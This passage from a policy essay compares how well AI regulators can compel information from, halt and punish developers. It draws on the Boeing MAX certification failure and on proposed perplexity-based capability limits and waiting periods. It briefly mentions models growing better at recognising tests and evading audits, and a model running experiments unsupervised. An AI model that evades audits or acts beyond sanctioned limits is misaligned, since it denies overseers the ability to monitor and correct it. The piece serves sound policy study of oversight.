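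Boeing first planned for its MCAS software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it act at low speeds. A safety argument for the original version didn't cover the one Boeing built, and the FAA had the authority to require a new assessment. The same problem arises when a developer uses one model's test results to support the release of another.

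#### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this finding with the FAA. It contradicted the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, although a single slow response doesn't prove that ordinary pilots would fail.

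In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed without knowing how much MCAS had changed. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. A reviewer who had seen that contract would have known to check Boeing's claims affecting pilot training most closely.

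#### When the default was to keep flying

A missing answer would have kept the MAX on the ground before certification, but by the time of the first crash the aircraft was in service, and the FAA needed a reason to stop it. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after that, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

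The estimate covered several decades, so officials may have thought that a few months carried little risk. The FAA let operation continue in the hope that nothing would go wrong in the meantime, much as the NRC had at Davis-Besse. An AI developer with a doubtful model already in use would probably ask a regulator to take the same risk, so the regulator needs to ask its strongest questions before release.

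#### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who check compliance on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with them. The FAA can still delegate approval of a critical new design, but only after validating the design's assumptions about human behaviour, the area where Boeing's mistake had done most damage.

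In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, roughly what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. As at Davis-Besse, a fine about equal to the gain is a weak deterrent. Prosecutors also charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Personal liability is a weaker threat than it sounds, because a jury has to decide what one employee knew in a company where thousands of people each knew something.

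### What AI laws allow

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union works like aircraft certification. The table compares what someone outside the developer can do under each of the main rules. The EU entry covers its rules on general-purpose AI models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. New York's law takes full effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Can an outsider compel information? | Can an outsider stop training or release? | Can an outsider punish a false statement? |
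|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes: the Commission can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation | Release, yes: it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Training, no express power | Yes: up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries and incident reports | No | Yes: up to $1 million per violation |
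| New York's RAISE Act | Partly: similar reports, plus registration | No | Yes: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No | Not under the accord itself |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers when a developer's answer is missing or unconvincing. It can ask for source code when it evaluates a model, and fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information or refusing access. It still needs a reason and enough qualified staff to use those powers, and withdrawing a popular model from the European market would be a very large step.

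The two state laws mostly require developers to describe their own risks. Kwon and Casper find that large developers have to send both states confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of internal use, but neither law provides an independent way to check that the summaries are accurate. The laws also let each company decide which model changes require a new disclosure. If a developer assesses an internal model in January and then improves it a little every day, the model may be much more capable by March, even though the company can describe each change as too small to report.

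The fines are small compared with developers' revenue. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The European maximum, 3% of annual revenue, is about 11 days' revenue. If a false statement avoids a six-week delay to an important product, either fine might be worth paying. The real deterrent is probably larger than the fine, because a state could count several violations and a company would also worry about its reputation.

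Neither state law punishes every wrong answer. California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which is fair to developers working with uncertain evidence. Under that exemption, Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR about training pressure probably wouldn't have been a violation even if Anthropic had given it to the state.

A company that publicly promised to follow the voluntary accord and then lied about doing so might still break laws, such as those on deceptive business practices. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, so a false statement about a major safety problem could mislead investors. But these laws protect customers and investors, so they may not cover a lie that increases the danger to everyone else without costing either group money.

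Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the reviewers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Registration could help a decision-maker avoid a bad auditor, but neither bill would have let an auditor stop a training run.

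New York City's experience shows how little an audit law can do when companies decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023 the city has required employers to get audits of some automated hiring tools and publish the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can conclude that its software plays too small a part in hiring to count. As in Dye's account of silence, an outsider who sees no audit can't tell why it is missing. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

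### The regulator that needs facts to ask for facts

This problem is harder with AI models that a company uses only internally. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information from it. But whether the law covers an internal model may depend on how much compute the developer used, what the model can do and how staff use it. Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator often can't demand these facts until it has established that the law applies.

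The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without taking part, and the department might never find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

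The EPA once had a similar problem with chemicals. Before it could require a company to test one, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people made or encountered it in large amounts. The risk was hard to show without the tests. A 2016 reform gave the EPA broader power to order tests without first showing either.

Registration solves part of the problem for AI. The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement with a state office before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. California has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper note that a register of companies doesn't show which internal models each one has. Internal deployment may not even have a clear start date, since a few researchers might try a model in May and half the company might depend on it by July.

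The European rules have a similar gap. A developer must give regulators a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market, but if the model is only used internally, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. They would hear about a serious incident, but only after the useful time for questions had passed.

When a developer's answer is missing or unconvincing, employees can report what they know. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. California's protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, but the person who notices that a model has been running experiments unsupervised may be an engineer on another team.

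The law would work better if it depended on something outsiders can see. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed and 40% utilisation used in the earlier chip-hour example, reaching that threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A regulator can't see the training run, but chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity utilities would know about a data centre of that size. The law could presume that anyone with that many chips is covered unless they show otherwise, so a developer could no longer avoid the rules by keeping quiet.

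Such a rule would also catch companies that use their chips to serve customers and never train a large model. Proving this, perhaps with billing records, would be a real burden for them. The rule could also miss a developer that spreads its chips among many small sites, or one that reaches dangerous capabilities with much less compute. The presumption would give the regulator a list of people to question, which is more than it has now, but the regulator would still need other ways to find the developers the rule missed.

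### Limits agreed in advance

A regulator wouldn't have to win an argument about each request if developers had to stop at a known limit. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist made the idea more concrete in November by arguing, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers should compare models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). The paper included some of OpenAI's own measurements, even though publishing them might help competitors.

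*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to limits they wouldn't cross until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and expected models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he set neither the first limit nor a starting date.

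Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal for the industry, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The limits could move as safety methods improved.

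This would reverse today's default for training. A developer that couldn't show that its monitoring worked would stay below the limit. OpenAI also has a good argument for applying the rule to every developer. It said that it had paused its own training without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. With a shared limit, a cautious developer would be less afraid of falling behind if it admitted that its evidence was weak.

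#### Whether perplexity can mark the limit

Unlike a compute limit, a limit on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) should reflect gains from better training methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, so a limit could stop a run partway through.

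Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 910 on a logarithmic scale. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.70, while the other splits it into 1,700 and gets 0.54. If the limit were 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, even though their models were equally good.

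Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this part. The companies would also need to use the same test passages, preferably ones an outsider keeps secret, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it unusually well. As long as each company runs its own code on its own text, the reviewer still has to accept a number it can't reproduce.

Pachocki has also acknowledged, according to InfoCom, that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stop pretraining just above the limit and then make the model much more capable with reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure of progress. That seems about right, provided the limit also includes tests of the finished model.

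OpenAI still hasn't said who would judge the evidence, which is the bigger gap. A developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to argue that it had met the milestone. If the developers decided together, each might be lenient with the others in the hope of similar treatment later. A regulator with access to the models could decide instead, but it would need evidence, staff and the power to refuse requests, which American reviewers mostly lack.

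#### A waiting period for everyone

Amodei's proposals would give the government more of that power. They would let it block unsafe models, and a law would stop companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems without matching safeguards. He would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build a more capable successor. Gupta quotes him calling this wait a "control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment. Constantin notes that the company did so weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

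A fixed wait has the same strengths and weaknesses as other rules that ignore the developer's own risk estimate. The reviewer only has to check that the company isn't using the model for research, which its computing records could show. But a harmless model waits as long as a dangerous one. If nobody tests the model during the 60 days, the delay adds little safety beyond slowing the pace, and the default afterward is again to go ahead.

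Some of Anthropic's critics think its ideas are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In October, safety advocates had complained that an earlier, leaked Anthropic bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Even a law that requires every risk report and evaluation reviewers have asked for can leave them in a weak position if it makes the final refusal too difficult.
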